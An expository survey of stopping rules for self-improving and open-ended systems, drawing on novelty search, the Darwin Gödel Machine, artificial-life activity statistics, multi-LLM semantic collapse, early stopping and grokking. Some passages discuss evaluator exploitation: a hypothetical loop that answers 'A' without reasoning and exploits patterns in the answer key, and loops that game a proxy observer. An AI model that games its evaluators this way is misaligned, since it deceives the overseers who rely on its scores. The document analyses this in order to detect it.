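With two outer walls removed from the hard maze, both methods almost always failed, and the difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs was not significant. The robot could now wander off into empty space, where each new finishing point counted as novel. In the closed maze, a robot had to learn to avoid walls to reach anywhere new, so the walls had helped the search.

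In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) also note that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. This is a serious problem for self-editing agents, because a program can change in endless ways without improving.

Woolley and Stanley's remedy is human judgement. They draw on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by picking the ones they like. Visitors bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made that picture the explicit target, all 20 automated attempts failed to reproduce it, though each ran for 30,000 generations. The comparison is uneven because the visitors were not trying to make a skull, and the researchers chose it as a target because it had turned out well. The failed attempts do show that resemblance to the skull is a poor guide to the steps that lead to it,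 but nobody knows whether the visitors could have produced a skull on request.

Woolley and Stanley's own experiment returned to the deceptive mazes and avoided this problem by fixing the goal in advance. A person watched the robots on a screen, picked promising ones, and could then start a short burst of novelty search or ordinary optimisation. This combination outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. The person evidently recognised something useful that neither the objective nor the sparseness formula captured. An automatic stopping rule would need a substitute for that judgement, such as a test of whether novelty is more than noise.

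Lehman and Stanley suggest a remedy that needs no human. In minimal-criteria novelty search, a candidate must meet a basic condition for viability before its novelty counts. The idea is modeled on natural evolution, where an organism must survive long enough to reproduce but need not improve on its parents. In the open maze, the condition might be that the robot stays inside the original boundary. They began to investigate the idea in 2010 and proposed it for problems without natural boundaries.

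A minimal criterion used as a stopping rule would work like Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk limit, so its effect would depend on where the operator sets it. Some self-editing coding agents already work under such a criterion.

### An archive of coding agents

To enter the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, an agent only has to run and still be able to edit code. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 agents (51.3 per cent) passed this test. The system discarded the rest, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce a successor.

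Among archived agents without a perfect score, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05. An untried agent that solves only 20 per cent of the tasks gets 0.047, so by then the system is almost as likely to choose the weak agent as the strong one.

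*Darwin Gödel Machine* compares this design with two simpler ones on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

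The version without an archive, which the paper calls the one without open-ended exploration, made almost no progress. It accepts any change that leaves the agent able to edit code, however much worse the agent has become, and it can't go back to an earlier agent. Its poor result therefore didn't come from insisting on higher scores. The version that always modifies the best agent does follow the score, and it did much better, though not as well as the full system. So tolerating declines helped only when the system also kept its earlier agents.

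The evidence comes from few runs. The full system was run three times on Polyglot and scored a mean of 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0 per cent is probably not just an unlucky run. The paper reports no repeat runs for the simpler versions or for SWE-bench.

Measurement error also makes it harder to interpret the two times an ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent scored below its own parent. Most agents were tested on at most 60 tasks, which gives a score between 20 and 50 per cent a standard error of five to six points, so a small dip could be bad luck rather than a real decline. Chance can also inflate scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Picking the top scorer from many candidates tends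 to favour one that was lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives better-scoring agents more children, on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* disputes this assumption because an agent's own score does not reliably match how well its descendants do.

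The paper uses the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. It measures an agent's potential by its clade metaproductivity, which combines the benchmark results of those descendants. An agent that scores 30 per cent but has descendants that score 50 therefore ranks above one that scores 40 and has only weaker descendants. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial.

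Nobody can know the true value when deciding, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants tested so far and uses Thompson sampling to decide where to continue. In its simplest form, this method draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, based on its record, and picks the clade with the highest draw. Suppose one clade has solved 30 of 100 tasks and another 2 of 10. The second has the worse record, but its true rate is very uncertain after so few tests, so it would be picked about a third of the time. A clade that keeps failing gradually loses its share of the budget, without anyone having to decide to halt it. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses the same measure to give credit for edits that don't raise the score immediately.

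This measure captures the right thing for a stopping rule, which is what a line of work will produce rather than how it scores today. But it becomes informative only after the operator has run some descendants, so it can't help the operator decide whether to run the first few. The mismatch between current scores and later results also doesn't make a low score a good sign, since it includes strong agents with weak descendants as well as weak agents with strong ones.

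### Searches that stalled and resumed

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs and revises its search methods along the way. It can change how it picks parent programs, what it tells the worker agents that write new programs, and how it tests the results, but it cannot change the official score. The researchers gave it 21 tasks, including programming contests, fast code for graphics chips and geometric puzzles, with at most 100 candidate programs for each.

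On seven of the tasks, no candidate improved on the starting program until the agent had revised its own research process. These runs are weak evidence against halting a run that shows no progress, because the first revision came after only two to eight candidates, and a rule that allowed ten failures in a row would not have halted any of them before then. Ahmed and colleagues also report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70 per cent of the improvement followed the first revision. Since that revision typically came after four candidates out of 100, most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without any revision. The researchers ran each task once and do not claim that particular revisions caused the gains.

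One of the seven runs shows why early failures can mislead. The agent was trying to speed up a routine called LayerNorm, and none of its first eight candidates beat the starting program. It traced seven of the failures to a rule in the test software about an indented import line. Once it knew this, it obtained a program about 16 times as fast as the standard version. The agent could not have told from the scores alone whether the eight programs were bad or there was a problem with the testing.

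Longer plateaus are a better test of patience, and several runs had them:

| Task | Candidates without meaningful progress | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Third-order autocorrelation (a mathematical construction) | 41 | New record after workers received the code of other strong candidates |
| Heilbronn triangle (spreading out 11 points) | 35 | New record after a change to how much computing time candidates could use |
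| AHC027 (planning a cleaning route) | 20 | 1.31 per cent gain from combining two programs |
| Circle packing | 17 | 0.25 per cent gain after workers received the best arrangement as data |
| Cloudcast (cheaper data transfer) | All those after candidate 24 | No further record |

A limit of 30 candidates without a new record would have halted the first two runs before they recovered. A limit of 42 would have allowed all four recoveries, but it would also have let the search on Cloudcast try 42 more candidates without improvement. Some of the recoveries were also small, and whether a gain of 0.25 per cent justifies 17 further attempts depends on what the improvement is worth to the user.

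*Organon* also describes a stepping stone that would not have been visible from total scores. In a task about reordering table columns, one program beat all others on a single dataset, but the agent had dropped it from the population long before. It had served as a parent only once, and all the leading programs descended from that one child. The agent noticed this by looking at results for each dataset separately, and then began to return to such specialists.

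The same policy of revisiting weak-looking programs failed on another task, VGG16. The agent reserved some attempts for redesigning older, more compact programs, but abandoned the policy after 13 redesigns failed to match the best results of their batches.

### The branches that led nowhere

Failures like these are common. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) examined HyperAgents, a system in which coding agents can also edit the procedure that generates their future changes. Each run produced 40 new versions, and a version went on to full testing only if it solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks. In the median run, 5 per cent of versions did so. When the researchers added a model that predicts the effects of a proposed change before the agent makes it, the median rose to 45 per cent. Many of the bad changes were therefore foreseeable. However, these figures measure only each version's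 own performance, so we can't tell from them how many of the weak versions could have had strong descendants.

An operator who sees a decline in scores needs to know how often declines end in success. Histories of successful agents show how often successes included a decline, which can be a very different figure. Suppose 200 branches all score below their parents at some point, and ten of them eventually produce an excellent agent. If no other branch produces one, every success included a decline, but 95 per cent of the branches that declined failed.

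To measure how often declining branches lead to better results, researchers would have to choose the branches before knowing their outcomes, continue all of them with the same budget, and count both failures and successes. Lehman and Stanley partly do this in their maze experiments by reporting every run, but they count whole runs rather than branches. A successful run tested about 35,000 robots on average, and probably only a small share of them were ancestors of the winner.

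With self-editing agents, even simple comparisons can be inconclusive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a comparison of two research agents as improvers, one designed by people and one discovered by an automated search. Each started from the same point and ran three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better improver. Larger experiments are expensive. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000 in 2025, so 40 runs, the number Lehman and Stanley used for each closed maze, would have cost about $880,000.

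## Measures that separate useful novelty from random change

A program that changes at random keeps producing new versions, so counting them can't show whether a self-improving system is still exploring productively. Novelty search did poorly in the open maze for this reason. Other measures are meant to discount random change. Some test whether an observer can learn from what the system produces, some compare the system with a run without selection, and some count only what survives.

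### Novelty an observer can learn from

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as programs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The definition has two conditions:

- The series is novel if, for every t and every T after t, some artifact T′ later than T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
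- The series is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A series of artifacts is novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet a later artifact that is harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the series always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

The first of three simple streams repeats the same program forever. In the second, each item records ten new coin tosses, and the observer guesses about half of the tosses wrong. In the third, item T is a program made of T routines, only one of which is new since the previous item. An observer who has seen t items knows t routines, so ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

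| Stream | Errors on item 10 after seeing 3 items | Errors on item 20 after seeing 3 items | Errors on item 10 after seeing 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patterned but new | 7 | 17 | 2 |

The random stream fails both conditions because its items are all equally hard to predict and studying them doesn't help. Only the patterned stream passes both. An observer who has seen three items finds item 20 harder to predict than item 10, and finds item 10 easier to predict after seeing eight items.

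Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a television that shows only static. At first the observer's predictions improve as it learns the statistics of the noise. After that, nothing new remains. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the observer keeps meeting novelty, but earlier channels don't help it predict later ones. The static example shows that short runs can mislead, because noise can look learnable while the observer is still getting used to it.

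The noisy television is a standard problem in research on curiosity. A simple way to make a learning agent curious is to reward it for prediction errors, so that it seeks out what it can't yet predict, but such an agent may never leave the television because its errors there never shrink. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later used this idea, known as learning progress, in robots that choose their own activities. In the table, learning progress on item 10 is the error after three items minus the error after eight. It is 0 for the constant and random streams and 5 for the patterned one.

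However, learning progress can be low because the observer has mastered the material, because the material is noise, or because it is too advanced. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find none of its versions novel. Expert players can learn from them, but an average player eventually can't, because the style of play becomes too strange. An operator who relied on too weak an observer would therefore mistake a successful run for noise and halt it.

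A single artifact that doesn't become easier to predict violates strict learnability, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that allows occasional failures. No finite record can violate novelty, though, because a surprising artifact may still appear later, so in practice an operator has to choose a time horizon. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible game tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

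### Exploits can be learnable too

Evaluator exploitation can satisfy both conditions. Suppose the loop that learned to answer "A" without reasoning had then found subtler patterns in the answer key, such as one letter being correct more often for geometry questions and another for long questions. If each new trick built on the last, an observer would find the later ones harder to predict and would learn something from the earlier ones. The run would meet the definition of open-endedness without the system getting any better at mathematics.

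Hughes and colleagues list specification gaming, also called evaluator exploitation, among the risks of open-ended systems. They also warn that a system working in a broad domain may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Their definition of open-endedness allows a remedy, because the observer's measure of error determines which features of an artifact matter. For example, an observer who cared only about sound reasoning would not find a new guessing trick interesting.

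But the same definition requires the observer to fix that measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's output and find open-endedness anywhere. Anyone who could fully specify what matters in advance could also write an evaluation signal that the system couldn't exploit.

An observer can also lose its independence if its judgements guide the system. Hughes and colleagues call this a proxy observer, because it is now part of the system. A loop rewarded for learnable novelty could then learn to exploit the observer's judgements, as it can with any other grader. *TerraLingua* avoids this by having a language model analyse the simulation's logs without feeding anything back to the agents.

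### A run with the selection removed

Researchers in artificial life have taken a different approach, which needs no observer. They ask how much of what happened would also have happened by chance. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) applied this test to Echo, John Holland's simulation in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and exchange genetic material. An agent that collects enough resources copies itself, sometimes with mutations.

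The researchers first gave every genotype (a distinct genetic sequence) an activity counter that rose by one for each time step in which the genotype existed. A genotype that helps its carriers should last longer and reach a higher count. But some genotypes last a long time by luck, so the researchers also ran a neutral shadow of each simulation. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduced with the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent died, a randomly chosen shadow creature died too. The shadow therefore had the same births and deaths as the original, but no genotype in it could have an advantage.

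Next, they compared the two sets of counters and found that low counts were more common in the shadow and high counts more common in Echo. In one run of 5 million time steps, the two curves crossed at about 210,000. Around this point, long survival starts to be evidence of usefulness rather than luck. Genotypes with counts from 170,000 to 250,000 had only recently survived long enough to suggest they were useful. New activity is the sum of these genotypes' counts divided by the number of genotypes present. Finally, the researchers subtracted the shadow's activity from Echo's.

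Subtracting the shadow's counter matters most when nothing is changing. With a mutation rate near zero, Echo contained a single genotype whose counter rose by one at every step, which looks like lasting success. The shadow's counter rose just as fast, so the difference was zero.

Bedau and colleagues used these figures to sort evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Number of genotypes or families | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
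|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never reached class 3 at any setting Bedau and colleagues tried. The fossil record did in two data sets, one of 7,111 families of organisms and the other of 3,358 families of marine animals. The comparison is uneven because the fossil record has no shadow, so they assumed instead that any family successful enough to leave fossils had adaptive value. They also acknowledge that there are more recent fossils to study than old ones, which makes diversity appear to grow faster than it did.

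### Passing the test and doubting it

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reports that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass. Up to 400 agents with evolving neural networks live on a grid, where they can move, turn, mate and kill. Reproduction does not depend on an outside score. Channon attached the counters to parts of the genetic rules that build the networks and ran the system 20 times. In a typical run of six million time steps, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising well above the shadow's. The number of different rules was bounded by design, so Geb qualified through its rising mean activity, a possibility that Bedau and colleagues had mentioned only in a footnote.

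Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. First, the shadow starts out identical to the real run but evolves separately, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population. Second, if the number of components is bounded, a single component that never disappears will raise the mean without limit. When Channon switched to the median, it rose in the shadow as well, and the difference between the two runs was not enough for a firm conclusion.

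To fix the first problem, Channon reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps. A component gained a point if it survived the interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and lost a point if it survived only in the shadow. A useless component is equally likely to gain or lose a point, so its score wanders around zero. No component in any run fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a score of +30 as evidence of usefulness. Geb also passed this stricter test, on both the median and the mean. Of the 20 new runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated.

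Even so, Channon could explain only Geb's first dominant strategy, in which agents turned in circles while fighting and mating, and some of the strategies that evolved against it. Later behaviours were practically impossible to identify. A human observer applying the definition of Hughes and colleagues might therefore find Geb unlearnable, although the activity statistics put it in the same class as the fossil record.

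A self-improving loop could also have a shadow. The operator would run a copy of the loop that replaces the acceptance gate with a lottery, accepting the same number of candidates in the same rounds, and compare how long edits last in the two runs. If edits last no longer under the gate than under the lottery, the gate isn't selecting anything and the changes are neutral drift. The shadow would need its own supply of candidates, because its versions would soon differ from those in the real run.

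The shadow can show that selection is at work, but not whether it favours the right things. An edit that happens to raise the score on the loop's 40 test questions may outlast its counterparts in the lottery, because removing it would lower that score. The "answer A" instruction would probably outlast nearly everything else, so it would count as a successful adaptation in the activity statistics.

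### Counting what survives

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues note in *The MODES Toolbox* that shadow runs are difficult to build for many systems because the researcher has to find and replace every event that involves selection. They propose a persistence filter instead. The program labels every organism at some moment A, and descendants inherit these labels. After t generations, the program checks which labels remain. It counts only the organisms from moment A that still have living descendants and ignores the rest as noise.

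The program then calculates four measures from the survivors. Change is the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors at the previous check, and novelty is the number that have never appeared among the survivors before. Complexity is the largest number of parts affecting fitness in any one genome in the population. Ecology is the diversity of the survivors.

The choice of t determines what the filter removes. Harmful mutations usually die out within a few generations, so a short wait is enough to filter them out. Neutral mutations can last much longer. In an asexual population of N individuals with no selection, the median time until everyone descends from a single member of the original population is about 2N generations, though the time is sometimes far longer. Selection shortens this time, and a wait of N generations was usually enough in Dolson and colleagues' experiments.

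Some drift still gets through. In one set of simulations, most populations of bit strings evolving towards a fixed goal had stopped producing novelty by the end. Only those with a high mutation rate reliably kept producing it. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than t. These populations also ended up less complex than those with the standard mutation rate. An operator who relied on the novelty count alone would have kept the high-mutation runs going.

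Comparing change with novelty is more informative. When the simulation penalised organisms for resembling one another, change stayed high but novelty did not increase, probably because the population was cycling through genomes it had already tried. A self-improving loop that keeps adding and deleting the same few rules would show the same pattern, but counting accepted edits would not reveal it.

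The filter doesn't work on whole versions in a loop with a single incumbent. Each accepted version is the ancestor of all later ones unless the operator rolls it back, so every other accepted change survives, including the false accepts. To use the filter there, the operator would have to track smaller units, such as individual rules in the instruction file, or keep several competing lineages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

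### Counting new problems that the system solves

New ideas can be tested by criteria other than survival. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The system regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if a newcomer does better. The paper measures the system's progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS).

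A new course counts only if, when it appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers the system has produced so far, and the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes trivial variations, and the second excludes impossible courses, which a random generator could produce endlessly.

Enhanced POET can also recognise a new kind of course without a description of its terrain. It ranks all the walkers by how well they do on each course and compares the rankings. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course full of stumps. A course poses a new kind of challenge only if it changes the ranking, however different its bumps are. The same idea could help identify new kinds of tests for coding agents.

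Wang and colleagues compared the count for the original POET system with that for the enhanced version, which could generate a much wider range of terrain. Over five runs of each, the original system's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations and stayed nearly flat until the runs ended at 60,000. Stopping it at the plateau would have been correct and saved two-thirds of the iterations. An enhanced run of 60,000 iterations takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores, so at that speed stopping early would save about eight days.

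The enhanced system's count grew more slowly after 30,000 iterations but kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which took the walkers longer to master. A rule that halted runs when their counts slowed would have wrongly stopped this one. Early in a slowdown, one can't tell from the count alone whether the system is running out of new courses or producing harder ones. The cause was known in the original system, because its terrain generator could produce only a few types of obstacle.

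To check whether the solved courses were real achievements, Wang and colleagues chose 15 of them from different stages of five runs. They tried training walkers on each course directly, with the same amount of computation that POET had used, and also tried starting on flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles. Both methods solved some of the early courses but did far worse than POET on those from the middle and late stages. The comparison favours POET because it includes only courses POET had already solved, but it still supports the view that other courses had served as stepping stones.

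### How long the measures have to wait

All these measures judge a change some time after it happens, and the wait can be long:

| Measure | What it waits for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original neutral shadow | Long-term trends over a whole run | 5 million time steps in Echo, 6 million in Geb |
| Shadow with resets | A component's lead over random survival | At least 30,000 time steps in Geb |
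| MODES filter | Living descendants after t generations | 500 to 4,000 generations in Avida, a simulation of self-copying programs |
| ANNECS | A solution to the new problem | No fixed limit; the original POET's plateau began after 20,000 iterations |

The figure for the shadow with resets follows from Channon's threshold, since a component needs 30 points and can gain at most one every 1,000 steps. Runs of self-editing agents are usually too short to use any of these waits unchanged. The MODES filter is the easiest to scale down because its wait depends on population size. With ten competing versions, the wait might be about ten generations.

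The filter discards any new idea that dies out before the check, even if it was a stepping stone that the system dropped too soon. The specialist program that Ahmed and colleagues found behind all the leading solutions in one task would have passed because it had a single successful child, but the filter would discard a similar program whose child failed by bad luck.

Judging whether growth has ended is harder still. In the formal definition of Bedau and colleagues, whether a quantity is unbounded depends on its behaviour as time goes to infinity. Dolson and colleagues point out that researchers have usually decided by looking at whether a graph flattens, which can mislead. They recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. This is more objective, but it is still an extrapolation and would not predict a breakthrough that changed the shape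 of the curve.

### Conversations that gain words but not ideas

Two experiments from 2026 applied measures of variety to groups of language models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. They ran this three times with each of five models, for 15 runs in total. The models' weights never changed, so the semantic collapse they studied differs from the collapse that can follow training on generated data.

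To track meaning, the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the distance between each block of ten rounds and the first block of the same run, where 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated. Over the last 500 rounds, this distance averaged only 0.192. Meanwhile, the number of different words kept growing, so an operator who measured novelty by vocabulary would have seen steady exploration even though the meaning of the conversations had hardly changed.

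Kong and colleagues also compared the models with people by matching Reddit discussions with model conversations of the same length and on the same topics. The human discussions moved 0.140 further from their starting point and scored 0.313 higher on the normalised Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains relative to its size.

The evidence for narrowing over time is weaker. Between the early and late parts of the 15 long runs, the Vendi score fell by only 0.020 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). This decline is only roughly comparable with the gap between models and people, because the text was divided differently for each measurement, but most of that gap seems to have existed almost from the start. A change detector that treated the first rounds as normal would therefore have found little, whereas comparison with an outside baseline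 showed the problem clearly.

The researchers then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including mixed groups of models, different prompts, more agents and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably restored a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, added far more noise to the conversations, but the noise all had much the same meaning. Between temperatures of 0 and 2, the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, while its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

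One intervention, training a model with rewards for varied output, did raise a diversity score that measured how much separate runs differed. In the transcripts, each run had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text, and the score rose because this text differed from run to run. A rule to continue any run while this score was rising would have missed the failure.

Kong and colleagues also tested whether the first 50 rounds could predict the distance at which a run would level off. Their forecasts were wrong by 0.060 on average. The standard deviation of those distances between runs was 0.056, so an operator could probably have done about as well by guessing the overall average every time.

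These conversations had no outside feedback, which most self-improving loops do have. A coding agent, for example, gets test results every round, which contain information the model did not generate. The experiment is therefore more relevant to loops in which models propose, discuss and judge changes without any outside check, and it doesn't show that a coding agent will run out of ideas.

### Picbreeder without people

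The second experiment comes from *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the image-breeding website Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with models that can interpret images. In each session, a model started from a published image or a random one, picked parents for 20 generations, and published the result with a title. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting six times.

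The researchers also included runs in which a random number generator made every choice, which served much the same purpose as a neutral shadow. For comparison, they used the images that people had bred on the original website. Recall measures how closely the images resemble 1,824 familiar things. The two coverage scores measure how widely the images spread in appearance and in the meaning of their model-written captions.

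| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The default model did no better than random choice on either coverage score, allowing for variation between runs. Its archives contained dozens of minor variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. But its recall was clearly higher, so its choices had made the images more recognisable but not more varied. Reporting only coverage or only recall would therefore be misleading.

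In the last row, the researchers gave the model a different personality for each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000. Semantic coverage rose to the level of the human archive, but 10 to 20 per cent of the images were dense, uninterpretable patterns that rarely appeared under other settings. The researchers compare them to adversarial images, which exploit weaknesses in a model's vision. Coverage depends on captions, so the score may have risen because the captioning model described each pattern as something different.

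A moderate amount of randomness improved most of the scores relative to the default. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the model's choices within each session with random ones, semantic coverage rose from 0.696 to 0.717 and recall stayed about the same, although the images tended to be less refined. When they made every such choice random, recall fell to 0.082. A rule that treated random choices as a sign of pathological drift would have penalised the moderate setting too.

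Earle and colleagues also suggest captioning the same image several times and measuring how much the descriptions vary. A recognisable fox should get a similar caption each time, while a meaningless pattern might be described as a feather, then a circuit board, then a storm. This check would remove some of the credit that noise now gets for seeming meaningful, but it would miss patterns that the captioning model misreads the same way every time.

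## Training experiments: temporary setbacks and lasting damage

Engineers have long had to decide when to stop training a neural network, and they can often check the decision by letting the training continue. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. Engineers also score the network on separate validation examples to see whether what it has learned carries over to new cases. Many self-improving agents edit text or code instead of weights, so the mechanisms may differ, but their operators must also decide whether to stop or continue when a score falls or stalls.

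### What patience buys

Early stopping is the oldest stopping rule for neural networks. Training error normally keeps falling, while validation error falls at first and then rises as the network starts to memorise its examples (overfitting). The operator stops training after the rise and keeps the version with the lowest validation error.

*Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) showed that real validation error curves can rise and fall many times. On one problem, the error reached 16 low points before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The lowest came at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep low point, at epoch 45, would have taken about a seventh of the time and given up an improvement of only 1.1 per cent.

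Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 12 practical problems, in 1,296 training runs. Each run recorded where every rule would have stopped, so the rules faced identical curves. Five of them give an idea of the range, with time and error relative to the second rule:

| Stop when the validation error | Training time | Test error | Runs in which the rule found the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has risen over 2 successive five-epoch periods | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
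| Is more than 2% above its lowest value | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| Is more than 5% above its lowest value | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Has risen over 8 successive five-epoch periods | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |
| Has risen a lot relative to current training progress | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The first rule stopped too early to find the best version in 41 per cent of runs, and the last in 20 per cent. But stopping too early did little harm. Moving from the first rule to the last cut the test error by only about 4 per cent, and training took about four times as long. The true rates of stopping too early are probably higher, because "best" here means the best version reached under any of the 14 rules. Prechelt's networks were also small, with at most 32 hidden units, and their later low points in error were never much deeper than the first. Experiments with other networks have found much larger late improvements.

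### Errors that rise and fall again

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs after giving 20 per cent of the training images a wrong label. In large networks, the test error rose as the network came close to fitting every example, including the wrong labels, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the examples, the error rose and stayed up, so stopping training early gave better results. In small networks, the error fell throughout.

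A large network and a medium one can therefore show the same rise, so the operator has to know a network's size relative to its data to tell whether it will recover. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) puts the boundary for one type of network at a width of 15 filters, again with 20 per cent wrong labels. In narrower networks, neither the test error nor the training loss fell within 4,000 epochs. The last rule in Prechelt's table uses a similar sign, letting training continue while validation error rises as long as training error is still falling quickly.

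A second descent makes an early halt false only if the error ends up below its first low point. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in some settings, such as one with 10 per cent wrong labels. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) makes this comparison for a model simple enough that a formula gives the end state of training. It calls early stopping beneficial if the estimated error is lower at the stopping point than after unlimited training.

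Most explanations for the recovery involve learning at several speeds. According to *Forget Me Not* (2025), the network gets worse while it memorises wrong labels and recovers as it learns hard, correctly labelled examples. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* traces the pattern to parts of the network that learn at different times, and finds that adjusting their step sizes makes early stopping work better. Uneven class sizes may have a similar effect. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found a double descent with 7 million collision events in classes of very different sizes, but not with 800,000 events in classes of equal size.

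### Success after a hundred thousand steps

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the division problems modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the problems, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to answer almost perfectly. Its validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000.

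Any of Prechelt's rules would have halted this run. At the usual batch size in these experiments, an epoch was about nine steps, so even the rule that requires eight successive rises would have stopped training after about 360 steps of steady increase. The saved model would have come from around step 100, when it had learned almost nothing that generalized. A rule based on validation accuracy would have had to allow about 100,000 steps without improvement.

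Waiting did not always help. On another operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the examples but had not generalised when training ended, even when trained on 95 per cent of all equations. The training settings also matter a great deal. Power and colleagues removed weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin. On a different task, with 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long.

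Because the settings matter so much, an operator can partly predict the wait without looking at the curve. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations and fitted

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where T is the time until generalisation begins, H the network's width, D the amount of data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalisation begin about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it begin only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation. It required hundreds of runs on one kind of problem, and nobody has a comparable record for a new self-improving agent.

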